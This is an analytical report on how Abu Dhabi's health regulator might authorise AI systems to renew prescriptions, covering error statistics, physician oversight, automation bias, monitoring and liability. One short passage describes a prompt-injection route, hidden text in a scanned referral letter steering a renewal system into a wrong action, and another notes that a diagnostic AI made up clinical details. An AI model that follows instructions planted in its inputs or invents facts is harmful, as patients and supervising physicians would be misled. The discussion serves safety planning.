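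If a system makes a serious error in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no serious errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$.

A test that allows no errors will often fail good systems. Suppose a system's true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of what the hospital claims. It would complete 3,000 cases without an error only about 37% of the time. If DoH instead allowed up to two serious errors in about 6,300 cases, it would have the same assurance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and this system would pass about 65% of the time. DoH would need about twice as many cases, and would have to be willing to say publicly that a system can make two dangerous prescriptions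 and still pass.

The bigger problem is that most renewals are easy. Among 3,000 patients on lisinopril, perhaps six will mention swelling of the lips or face. Even if the system catches all six, that is too few cases to rule out a miss rate as high as 39%. The hospital would see an excellent overall error rate but know almost nothing about how often the system makes the error most likely to kill someone.

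A better safety case would therefore add a second test of only dangerous cases. If the system caught the swelling in 300 out of 300, the hospital could put the miss rate below about 1 in 100. With swelling in about 1 patient in 500, that would mean fewer than 1 bad renewal in 50,000 from missed swelling. The hospital could never show a rate that low by watching ordinary renewals. But the 300 cases would have to come from old records or actors, and they are only useful if they resemble real patients, who are more likely to say that they woke up looking funny and it went down by lunch than to report facial swelling.

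The case should also list what the evidence leaves uncertain. If only 90 of the 3,000 patients spoke Malayalam, the system's error rate for that group could be as high as about 1 in 30 even if it made no errors with those 90. The hospital could run more tests in Malayalam or keep those patients at A2 until it had done so. Liu also proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions for allowing it are not met. For instance, if the link to the laboratory went down, the system would go back to drafting renewals for a doctor.

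An application like this takes a lot of work for one drug, and some of that work depends on judgement. Liu wants independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same task-action pair, and of how much work the scheme would create. The paper's examples illustrate the reasoning but do not show that any delegated action is safe. The paper also treats greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital that prepared all this evidence might sensibly decide to stay at A2.

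### Activities that depend on each other

Passing a system on each activity separately does not guarantee that it can do the whole job safely. Suppose that a prescription renewal takes five linked activities: reading the record, questioning the patient, deciding whether the drug still suits her, setting the dose and duration, and telling her when to seek help. If the system gets each one right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right in $0.98^5$ of cases, or about 90%. About 96 in 1,000 renewals would contain at least one error. To get the whole renewal right 98% of the time, the system would need to get each activity right about 99.6% of the time.

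The errors may not be independent. If the system errs on the same few confusing patients at every step, as many as 98% of renewals could be entirely right. If no patient is affected by more than one error, the figure is 90%. Real systems probably fall in between. Some errors are also harmless, and a later step will sometimes catch an earlier error, as when the patient mentions an allergy that the system missed in her record.

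Testing each activity separately can also miss how the system handles errors from earlier steps. An assessor testing the dosing step will normally supply an accurate record, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the record or the dosing step caused a wrong dose. In use, the dosing step receives whatever the earlier steps produced, including their mistakes. The tests may never have covered what the system does with a potassium result that belongs to another patient.

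Serious errors add up in the same way. If DoH knew only that each of the five activities had a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000, it could conclude only that the combined rate was below about 1 in 200. At 10,000 renewals a month, that would allow up to 50 serious errors. A test of 3,000 complete renewals could directly support a combined rate below 1 in 1,000. DoH should ask for a test of the complete sequence whenever one system performs several activities in a row. Testing the activities separately would still help identify which step had failed.

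This matters because hospitals will probably want software that does several things in a row. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected more autonomous AI to start and coordinate consecutive activities, and one nurse thought it would "take a lot of the organisational work off us". In surgery, experimental robots have joined sections of bowel under supervision in controlled conditions, but *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, cautions that such achievements do not establish that a robot can manage an operation or a patient.

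Linked activities can also stretch over months. A system might renew a drug in January, put off a blood test in March and raise the dose in April. Each decision could be defensible at the time, but together they could leave the patient with less and less room for a mistake, which no test of a single renewal would measure. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes reassessing the system's authority as that room shrinks, taking into account whether a clinician could realistically take over.

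### Whether consultations divide into activities

Many family doctors would object to assessing competence one activity at a time, because patients' problems do not come divided into activities. A woman comes in for her blood pressure medication, mentions that she is tired, and says as she is leaving that her husband has moved out. A good doctor may decide that the blood pressure can wait. That decision is hard to assign to any one activity, and a regulator that licenses activities may never test for it.

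The objection also applies to less dramatic cases. Lisinopril commonly causes a dry cough. DoH might authorise one system to renew it and another to decide which patients with a cough need an appointment. For a patient with this cough, the first system might find good readings and no dangerous side effects and renew the prescription, while the second finds no sign of pneumonia and advises rest. Both systems could pass their assessments with decisions like these, and the patient would go on coughing until somebody thought to change the drug. A doctor who handled both problems would probably have connected the cough to the lisinopril.

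People who train doctors have also met this difficulty, and they responded by making the activities larger. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* describes a move from EPAs for single clinical skills to broader ones, such as managing a primary care clinic. The trainers aimed for about 30 to 40 EPAs over a four-year programme, partly to keep the number manageable and partly to match how family doctors work. They also wanted several assessors to observe each activity over time. DoH could likewise assess a larger activity, such as "managing an adult with high blood pressure", which would cover the cough, the tiredness and the tablets.

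Larger activities are harder to test, however. A hospital can collect 3,000 lisinopril renewals fairly quickly and get two physicians to agree on which were dangerous. It would have far fewer complete cases of high blood pressure managed for a year, and the physicians would disagree more about them. Authorising an AI system to manage a clinic would be close to giving it a general licence, and most of the reasons for assessing activities separately would count against doing so.

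A system authorised only for a narrow activity does not have to deal with the husband or the tiredness, but it does have to notice that something lies outside its job and refer the patient. An assessor can test this by planting such remarks among ordinary renewals and counting how many the system passes on. The assessor would also have to count unnecessary referrals, since a system that referred everyone would otherwise get a perfect score without saving any work. This would not reproduce what a good family doctor does, but the fairer comparison is with the many doctors who already renew routine prescriptions from the record without speaking to the patient.

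Assessment by activity is therefore most convincing for frequent tasks of limited scope in which experts can agree on what went wrong. Prescription renewal is among the best candidates in medicine. The approach is much less convincing for a first appointment with a patient whose problem nobody has yet identified. If DoH received an application for that kind of work, it would do better to test whole consultations, with a physician approving each decision, than to rely on separate passes in history-taking, diagnosis and prescribing.

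## Physician oversight, referral and monitoring

A system that passes its assessment will still make mistakes, and Abu Dhabi's framework relies on physicians to catch them. Yesil understands it to require both developers and healthcare providers to maintain "active clinical oversight". The official summary refers more vaguely to the oversight of AI systems, which could mean supervision by a physician in the hospital or by DoH.

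The public summaries do not set out a supervising physician's duties. They do not state whether the physician must know the patient or practise in the relevant specialty, or how many cases one physician may supervise. The caseload matters most, because if one physician could be responsible for 20,000 renewals a month, the requirement would cost hospitals little but also do little to protect patients.

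Physicians have long supervised nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that this supervision has no standard protocol. DoH therefore has no single model to copy. In some places these clinicians practise without a physician's involvement. In others they work under a written agreement that may include checks of their prescriptions or charts, or under a physician who delegates each task and stays nearby.

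### Approval, live supervision and later review

Approval before each action, live supervision and later review all count as physician oversight, but they differ in what happens when the physician is busy. If a prescription-renewal system needs approval before it acts, the prescription waits. Under live supervision, the prescription goes out unless somebody stops it. With later review, the patient may have taken the tablets for weeks before the physician checks the prescription.

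The table applies each form to 10,000 lisinopril renewals a month. The times are invented.

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Physician time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Errors visible in the draft or the record | Anything the system failed to ask the patient | 333 hours, at two minutes per renewal |
| Live supervision | Conversations going wrong, and faults that hit many patients at once | Errors that raise no alarm | 360 hours, with one physician on duty 12 hours a day |
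| Later review of a sample | Patterns across many patients | Most individual errors | 42 hours, for 500 cases at five minutes each |

Of these, only approval can stop every kind of visible error before it reaches a patient. Its weak point is anything the system failed to ask the patient, as it is for the summaries Amal writes for doctors. Approval also creates a queue, so a patient whose tablets run out on a Saturday may wait until Monday.

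Vedadi and colleagues describe how live supervision works in Mo, a chat service on the telehealth platform Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations from the start and assigns every other conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. At the end, the practitioner reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. This supervision is thorough, but the number of available doctors limits how many patients Mo can serve.

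A hospital could do something similar with renewals by holding each prescription for 15 minutes so that a physician could cancel it. But at the workload shown in the table, the physician on duty would face about 28 renewals an hour. Checking them all would take as much effort as approving them, so live supervision saves time only if the physician looks mainly at the cases that the software flags, and its quality then depends on how well the software flags problems. Live supervision is most useful against sudden faults, such as a laboratory link that starts attaching results to the wrong patients, because a physician who notices a few odd cases can stop the system before there are hundreds.

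Later review takes little work but is slow to find errors. If 10 of the 10,000 renewals each month are dangerous, a random monthly sample of 500 has only about a 40% chance of including even one. Over six months the chance rises to about 95%, but by then the system will have issued about 60 dangerous prescriptions. Reviewers can improve their chances by selecting risky cases, such as patients who went to an emergency department within a month of a renewal. They would still need a random sample to estimate how often the system errs overall.

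According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls in advance. By that standard, reviewing only a sample of prescription renewals would be too weak. A hospital might justify sampling if strict limits on which patients the system may handle served as the advance control, and if an initial period in which physicians approved every renewal had gone well. Utah has staged its review of an AI prescription service in roughly this way.

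### Referral to a physician

Once physicians stop approving each case, patients depend heavily on the system to recognise when it needs a physician. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* discusses the idea of a licensed AI agent that would hand over cases that fall outside its scope or look serious. A simple rule can tell that a patient is 76 when the limit is 75, but recognising that "my mouth felt tight on Tuesday" might be serious takes clinical judgement, which the system may lack in the cases where it matters.

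Suppose 1,000 patients use a system and 50 of them need a physician. At its standard setting, the system refers 96% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950. At a more cautious setting, it refers 98% of the 50 and 40% of the other 950.

| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Referred and need a physician | 48 | 49 |
| Referred but do not need one | 190 | 380 |
| Total referred | 238 | 429 |
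| Need a physician but are missed | 2 | 1 |

The cautious setting catches one more patient but adds 191 referrals, which would take about 32 hours of physician time at ten minutes each. That time would be well spent if the patient had a swelling airway, but not if her blood pressure was slightly above the limit. A single setting for all dangers therefore makes little sense. The hospital could have the system refer every mention of swelling, however vague, and use a less cautious setting for borderline readings.

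More referrals can even make patients less safe. About one in five referred patients needs a physician at the standard setting, and about one in nine at the cautious setting. Physicians who see mostly healthy people may start to review cases less carefully. If they recognise the problem in 95% of the referred patients who need them at the standard setting, they help about 46 of the 50. If the extra volume lowers that rate to 90% at the cautious setting, they help only about 44, even though the system refers one more patient who needs a physician.

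The 96% figure is also less certain than it looks. If it came from a test in which the system caught 48 of 50 patients who needed a physician, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to above 99%. A test of that size could not distinguish the two settings. With separate groups of patients, reliably distinguishing 96% from 98% would take about 1,100 patients who need a physician at each setting. DoH would have to ask for a test built mostly from difficult cases, as with the dangerous cases in the lisinopril application.

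A correct referral can still fail if nobody responds in time. A patient who reports a swollen tongue at two in the morning needs an ambulance, but placing her in a queue that opens at eight would count as a referral in the hospital's statistics. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends that studies of patient-facing systems report how the systems escalate cases and what safety-netting advice they give, meaning advice on which signs should make patients seek help, and where. A referral rule for Abu Dhabi would need at least a time limit for each level of urgency and a named person or service that must respond.

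Cases that are uncertain but not emergencies also need a referral route. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that Vedadi and colleagues describe, sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. The service then adds the answer to its knowledge base. That works for general questions, but it would be too slow for a patient waiting at a pharmacy.

### A trial of approval before advice

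The fullest test of physician approval is Google's 2025 study of g-AMIE, a version of its diagnostic system AMIE. The system interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal advice. A separate program screens every reply and rewrites any that contain advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician can edit both before sending the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

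Vedadi and colleagues ran a randomised crossover study in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The actors took each scenario to g-AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then supervised the cases without knowing whether a person or a program had done the interview, and 19 other physicians judged the results.

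The supervisors accepted g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Supervision took about 40% less physician time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. The independent judges rated the overall result favourably in 68% of scenarios with g-AMIE, 35% with the early-career physicians and 43% with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

The supervisors' edits contributed little to that success. They improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. The judges found no significant gain from editing across the measures of care quality, and they rated the supervisors' final decisions favourably in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. High acceptance also did not mean that the drafts were right. An automated comparison with the scenarios found g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 49 of 60, so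 at least seven of the 56 accepted messages came from cases where it was wrong, although an edit may have corrected it.

Supervision may still be useful. The supervisors reliably removed details that g-AMIE had made up, and some of their edits added urgent tests or a higher level of care. They could not contact patients, which several disliked, and g-AMIE's long notes were tiring to read. Supervisors and judges may also have wanted different things from a note, since some supervisors edited with billing or the next doctor in mind. All the patients were actors, and the study compared supervision times with times from an earlier study rather than measuring both together.

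The result does point to a problem that grows as AI improves. Let $q$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong drafts that the physician corrects, and $h$ the share of right drafts that the physician spoils. Review changes the share of correct results by

$$qc-(1-q)h.$$

If physicians correct half of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 1% of the right ones, review lowers overall accuracy once fewer than about 2% of drafts are wrong. The g-AMIE study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, so physicians would probably find less to correct in a current system. But this calculation weights all errors equally. In lisinopril renewals, wrongly changing a good draft usually causes a delay, but correcting a bad one may prevent a death. Physician approval could therefore be worth keeping even when far fewer than 2% of drafts are wrong, though mainly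 for the dangerous cases.

### Physicians who follow wrong advice

The g-AMIE study included no deliberately wrong drafts, so it cannot show how often a supervisor would approve one. Other researchers have tested this directly. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, can lead physicians to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44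 physicians in Pakistan. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six written cases, but for one group the suggestions on three cases contained planted errors. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the other. All of the physicians had completed training in AI, which evidently did not prevent the errors from misleading them.

Later studies found lower but still worrying rates. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), over-reliance on incorrect answers was 23.9% with an agentic model and 27.4% with a non-agentic version. Physicians also distrusted correct answers in 4.6% of cases with the agentic model and 52.9% with the non-agentic one. "Trust" here meant ranking an answer as the one to rely on most, which commits a physician less than signing a prescription. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found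 a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. The bias was no more frequent under time pressure, possibly because there were too few cases to detect an increase, but the errors were more serious.

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also don't transfer directly to renewals, where errors would be much rarer. In Qazi's trial, half of one group's cases contained an error. If one renewal draft in 1,000 were dangerous, a physician approving 200 an hour would see one about every five hours. Physicians probably find it harder to stay alert when almost every draft is fine, so they could miss a larger share of dangerous renewals than the experiments suggest.

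Failures can also combine. *Agentic AI in medicine* gives an example in which an outsider inserts an instruction into material the system reads, the system follows it and takes a wrong action, and a trusting clinician accepts the result. Hidden text in a scanned referral letter could mislead a renewal system in this way, and the physician would see only a normal-looking draft.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends designs that keep the reviewer active, such as showing the model's confidence and requiring a documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the record. Both are easy to add, although physicians can start confirming out of habit. A stronger measure is to have physicians reach their own decision before they see the draft. Doing this every time would lose most of the time the AI saves, but a hospital could do it for one renewal in fifty.

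A hospital could also mix invented dangerous renewals into the approval queue, much as airport security services add fake images of weapons to luggage scans to check that screeners are paying attention. If physicians caught 40 of 50 in a month, the hospital would know that about a fifth of real ones might be getting through. The software would have to block any planted prescription that a physician approved, so that it never reached a pharmacy. DoH could make the catch rate a condition of authorisation, which would test supervision far better than requiring a physician's signature.

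### Loss of skill

Supervisors also need to be able to do the work they supervise, and using AI may erode that ability. The best-known warning comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

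The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The patients examined without AI might have differed between the periods, or the doctors might have been busier. The study also covered only 19 doctors over a few months. The result is still troubling because these doctors were experienced and the change came quickly. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists deskilling among the harms that researchers do not yet know how to measure.

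Renewing a lisinopril prescription is easier than performing a colonoscopy, and a doctor who stops doing renewals probably won't forget why potassium matters. The risk is greater for new doctors, who may never gain the experience of hearing many patients describe side effects. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI takes on more of their cases, because oversight depends on it. To keep doctors in practice, an Abu Dhabi hospital could reserve a share of renewals for them to handle unaided. The hospital could then also compare doctors' current error rate with the system's, and would have enough practised staff to take over if DoH suspended the system.

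### Monitoring after authorisation

Supervision of individual cases needs to be part of monitoring the whole system, which hospitals may be neglecting. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. This is weak evidence about hospital practice, because Yesil does not name the review and a study may omit monitoring that the hospital had in place. It does suggest that researchers have published few models for DoH to adopt.

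El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, call this kind of monitoring algorithmovigilance, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the tracking of side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Both rely partly on incident reports, which can reveal harms that no test anticipated, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it with the system. For example, a woman whose airway swells while she is taking lisinopril may go to an emergency department across town, where the doctor sees an ordinary prescription. If the shared record showed that an AI system had renewed it, and which version, the doctor would at least know where to report the reaction.

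The hospital also can't calculate an error rate from incident reports, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. It needs routine measurements too, because a system's performance can drift even when the software hasn't changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists shifts in patients, clinical practice, equipment and coding among the causes. For the renewal system, the cause might be a laboratory that starts to report potassium differently or a popular new medicine that interacts with lisinopril.

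*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that overall figures can hide such a change if it affects only one hospital or patient group. Suppose one clinic accounts for 500 of the 10,000 monthly renewals, and its rate of dangerous errors rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The clinic's errors would rise from one every two months to five a month, but the total would rise only from about 10 a month to 14 or 15, which could easily happen by chance. The hospital would have to track each clinic separately to see the increase.

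The override rate, the share of the system's decisions that physicians change, is a convenient measure because it is available immediately, whereas the harm from a bad prescription may take months to appear or never be traced. But a falling rate may mean either that the software has improved or that physicians have stopped reading its decisions. Planting errors and checking whether physicians catch them would help to distinguish the two.

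The harder problem is deciding when a poor monitoring result should lead to action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* describes this as unsettled and calls for research on which measures should trigger action, including when true outcomes are scarce or arrive late. The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi (DoH) could still require each hospital to set its limits before launch. For example, a hospital might suspend automatic renewals the same day if the system misses any case of airway swelling, and review a modest rise in unnecessary referrals within a month. Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a hospital to argue against a suspension because it would be expensive. DoH already has a separate risk management protocol under its Responsible AI Standard, which may cover some of this.

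### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Updates are easier to control than drift because they are deliberate. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with version control, pass criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 proposal for heart tests that use AI, adds that the hospital should keep its own record of the version in use rather than rely on the vendor's.

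The same proposal extends reassessment to changes outside the software, including new devices, altered data feeds, different patients and a redesigned workflow. The extent of the reassessment would depend on the change. In the renewal example, a fix to the login page might need only a quick check that the system's decisions have not changed. A new laboratory feed would require tests of how the system reads results. A new underlying language model should probably count as a new clinician and go through the full assessment again, even if the app looks the same.

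Repeating an assessment can take less work than the original. The hospital could run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past renewals and have physicians read only the cases where the versions disagree. Two physicians can read 40 such cases in an afternoon. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the hospital would also need to rerun the test of dangerous cases. It should keep those cases from the developer and replace some each time, since a developer who knew them could tune the system to pass.

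However, replaying past conversations cannot show how patients will respond to a new version's questions. For example, patients may mention fewer symptoms if an update makes the system friendlier and quicker. After a major update, the hospital could return to physician approval for the first few hundred renewals, if it still has enough physicians who are used to doing them.

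## Abu Dhabi's existing rules and responsibility for harm

Even a well-supervised system will sometimes harm a patient, and the AI Clinician Framework is only one of the rules that would then apply. DoH already had a policy and a standard on AI in health care, and federal law governs who may practise medicine and who is responsible for mistakes. Most of these rules assume that a person makes the clinical decisions.

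### The 2018 policy

The Department of Health Abu Dhabi (DoH) published its first AI policy in April 2018. In the announcement, *The Department of Health Becomes Region's First Entity* (2018), acting undersecretary Mohamed Hamad Al Hameli called AI the "true path" to developing the emirate's health care.

The Department of Health Abu Dhabi's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Healthcare Sector* (2018) treats AI as "supportive technology", which helps people make decisions but does not replace their judgement. Under the policy's definition, such technology "requires a human to make final decisions" and to be responsible for whatever the technology does. The definition ends with a stray quotation mark and the words "or similar", probably left over from a draft, so its exact wording is a poor basis for firm conclusions. Still, a system that renews prescriptions by itself clearly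 does not fit the definition.

The policy also has rules that would matter after an accident. Hospitals must make clear where AI enters a patient's care and where its role ends and the physician's begins. They must report known or suspected AI incidents to DoH. Recognised international agencies must certify the software and each major upgrade. Developers are accountable to users, but the policy describes this mainly as a duty to disclose information and has no rule on compensating patients.

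It is unclear whether the 2018 policy still applies. The Responsible AI Standard cites an AI policy from June 2025, which may have replaced it. If the older definition is still in force, it is probably the biggest obstacle in DoH's own rules to an AI clinician system.

### The Responsible AI Standard

The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi issued the Standard in October 2025. It covers all licensed healthcare entities that develop, buy or use AI, including AI agents. The table lists the most relevant requirements and applies them to the lisinopril example.

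| Subject | Requirement | For a renewal system |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | AI must "always function under human oversight", with set points for involving a person | The hospital must decide which answers or test results bring in a physician |
| Clinical authority | Clinicians "should retain ultimate decision-making authority" in AI-assisted care | Open to more than one reading |
| Notice | Patients must learn when AI contributes to a decision, and what its limits are | The app must tell the patient that software is handling her renewal |
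| Opting out | Patients must learn of their right to opt out "where applicable" | The hospital probably needs a way to renew prescriptions without AI |
| Records | Logs must cover inputs, outputs and versions, and trace each decision to a responsible party | The log must hold the patient's answers, the test results used and the version |
| Location | Computing and storage must be in the UAE, including the backup site | The hospital cannot send her answers to a model running abroad |

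DoH does not explain when the right to opt out applies, and the right is of little use to a patient whose tablets run out on Friday if the first appointment with a doctor is three weeks away. To honour the right, a hospital would have to keep enough clinicians to renew prescriptions in time for patients who refuse the AI.

The location rule also applies to development and support teams, which should have remote access only from within the UAE. An engineer in Boston could not log in to repair a fault that was harming patients, so a foreign developer would need staff in the country or a local partner. The rule should make evidence easier to secure after an accident, because local investigators could reach the computers that hold the logs.

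The Standard also sorts AI by the risk that remains after safeguards. Hospitals may not deploy a system with very high remaining risk. A high-risk system needs conformity assessments before and after deployment to check that it meets the applicable requirements, in coordination with DoH's Data and Digital Governance Office. A renewal system that acts alone would presumably count as high-risk, at least at first. It might need a conformity assessment as well as DoH's authorisation and the federal device approval, unless DoH combined its own two reviews. The hospital's own staff appear to rate the risk initially, and they would have some incentive to call the system medium-risk.

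The Standard's revision date has passed, and no new version is publicly known. A missed revision date does not normally cancel a standard, so the 2025 text is presumably still in force.

### Whether a system may act without approval

A renewal system at level A3 on Liu's scale sends prescriptions that no doctor has individually approved. Whether a hospital could use such a system without breaching the Standard depends mostly on the clauses about oversight and clinical authority.

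The oversight clause is easier to satisfy. The Standard accepts either "human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop mechanisms". It defines neither term, but a person in the loop usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can step in. DoH therefore seems to have accepted in 2025 that some AI would act without a person approving each action. But the clause also covers financial and administrative software, so DoH may have been thinking of billing when it allowed human-on-the-loop oversight.

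On a strict reading of the clause on clinical authority, clinicians have ultimate authority over a decision only if they make it. When software renews a prescription without a doctor knowing, no clinician has made that decision. The Standard's opening principle supports this reading, since it calls for technology that "augments rather than replaces the human element". Under this reading, the hospital would have to stay at A2, with a doctor approving each renewal.

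On a looser reading, "ultimate" authority means the power to make the final decision. A consultant has ultimate authority over a hospital ward even though junior doctors prescribe all night without calling her, because she sets the rules and can change any prescription in the morning. A physician could supervise a renewal system in much the same way. This reading is more convincing if the hospital holds each prescription for a few hours or limits the system to actions that a doctor can reverse.

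A hospital could make two narrower arguments, but neither is strong. The first is that the clause covers only "AI-assisted" care, and a system working alone does not assist anyone. That reading would remove the protection where patients need it most, which DoH is unlikely to have intended. The second is that "should" makes the clause a recommendation, since most other clauses use "must" or "shall". But DoH also uses "should" in the rule on remote access, and it describes the whole document as minimum requirements.

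A hospital could avoid much of the dispute by having the doctor decide earlier. The doctor would see the patient once a year, decide that lisinopril could continue for twelve months, and list the checks the patient must pass before each three-month supply. The system would only release or withhold the next supply. This resembles an ordinary repeat prescription, and a clinician has clearly made the treatment decision. However, the system would still judge whether "my lip was a bit puffy" counts as swelling. The arrangement also wouldn't work for a system that decides which patients with a cough need an appointment, because no doctor has seen those patients yet.

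DoH probably favours something like the looser reading, because publishing a route to authorisation for AI clinician systems would make little sense if the Standard prohibited every system that could use it. Lawyers also often treat a later, more specific rule as overriding an earlier, general one, but that argument is weaker if the framework is only guidance. DoH could settle the matter with a sentence in the revised Standard on what clinical authority means for an authorised system.

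### Federal law and the limits of DoH's power

DoH can change its own Standard, but it must comply with federal statutes. The three that matter most for the renewal system were not written for software that treats patients by itself.

Federal Law No. 5 of 2019, which governs the practice of medicine, requires doctors to hold a licence from the health authorities. Software cannot meet the conditions for a licence, which include a medical degree and fitness to practise. The law also does not clearly let the authorities license anything other than a person.

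Federal Decree-Law No. 4 of 2016, amended in 2023, governs medical liability. It defines a medical error as a mistake caused by not knowing what a practitioner of the same level should know, departing from recognised professional standards, or failing to take due care. A bad outcome alone does not count as an error. Patients must take a claim to a committee of medical experts before a court will hear it. The committee determines whether there was an error, whether it caused the harm and how much each person contributed. Practitioners must have liability insurance, and a gross error can also be a crime. The risk of prosecution may make physicians cautious about supervising software whose decisions they never see.

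The third statute, Federal Decree-Law No. 38 of 2024, covers medicines and medical devices. The Emirates Drug Establishment, a federal agency created in 2023, has taken over device approvals from the Ministry of Health and Prevention. A DoH authorisation would not replace the agency's approval.

Within these limits, DoH can still require a hospital to name a responsible physician, limit that physician's caseload, buy extra insurance and keep logs for years. It can punish breaches of the Standard under the disciplinary regulations for Abu Dhabi's health sector. Its detailed rules could also affect claims for compensation, because an expert committee considering what a careful hospital would have done will probably look at what DoH required.

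DoH cannot protect a doctor or a developer from liability under a federal statute. It also lacks full authority to relax the rule that keeps computing in the UAE, because a 2019 federal law on health data restricts sending patients' information abroad.

### A renewal that should have been stopped

Suppose the 58-year-old woman who takes lisinopril opens the hospital's app on a Tuesday. Asked about side effects, she types that her lip was puffy on Sunday but fine by lunch. The system classifies this as minor and renews the drug for three months, and the pharmacy hands over the tablets the next morning. Nine days later her tongue swells and she spends four days in intensive care. She survives but loses two months' pay. A physician supervises the system by reviewing 500 of its 10,000 monthly renewals, but hers was not in the sample.

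Who should be held responsible for her injury depends on why nobody stopped the renewal. The table lists some possible findings about that. The right-hand column is a judgement about fairness and where a claim would probably go, since no UAE court is publicly known to have decided such a case.

| What the investigation finds | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The system handled vague descriptions of swelling badly, and the developer's tests had shown this | The developer, and the hospital if it had seen the tests |
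| An unauthorised update had made the system worse | The developer if it installed the update unannounced, otherwise the hospital |
| The hospital's records mentioned earlier swelling, but its data link did not pass this on | The hospital |
| The system referred her, but the message went unread overnight | The hospital, and the physician on call if there was one |
| The supervising physician had seen similar cases and reported none of them | The physician, and the hospital if it ignored other warnings |
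| Everyone followed the rules, and this was one of the rare errors the authorisation allowed for | Possibly nobody |

The developer is in a weaker position here than a company that sells decision support. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer that sold a system to make those decisions itself could not easily rely on such a clause. The woman might still find it hard to pursue the developer, particularly a foreign one, and DoH may be able to do so only through the hospital's contract.

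The hospital is the most likely target of a claim, both for that reason and because it chose the system and invited her to use it. It would have to show that it used the authorised version within its permitted scope and told her that software was handling the renewal. The Standard also requires it to assign people to monitor the system's output, review flagged cases and report harm. Being unable to name those people would count against the hospital even if the software had worked as designed.

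The supervising physician's responsibility depends on what her job involved. If the prescription carried her name, a committee might treat her as the prescriber and ask why she had not read the patient's message. If her job was to review a sample of cases, it would be fairer to ask whether she reviewed them carefully and acted on what she found, because she could not have caught a case that nobody showed her. A hospital should therefore put her duties in writing before launch, including how many cases she reviews and whether she can switch the system off. The "physician accountability" in the Emirates 24|7 summary could describe either arrangement.

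The hospital's or physician's liability insurer would normally pay for a medical error, but a policy that covers errors by licensed practitioners may not cover errors by software. The hospital should ask about this before the first renewal, because afterwards the insurer has a reason to say no. The woman's health insurer would pay for her intensive care and might try to recover the cost. It would bear more responsibility if it had pushed her towards the system, for example by refusing to pay for a doctor's appointment. The 2018 policy already called for insurers to define the role of AI in their own services, but it did not cover this situation.

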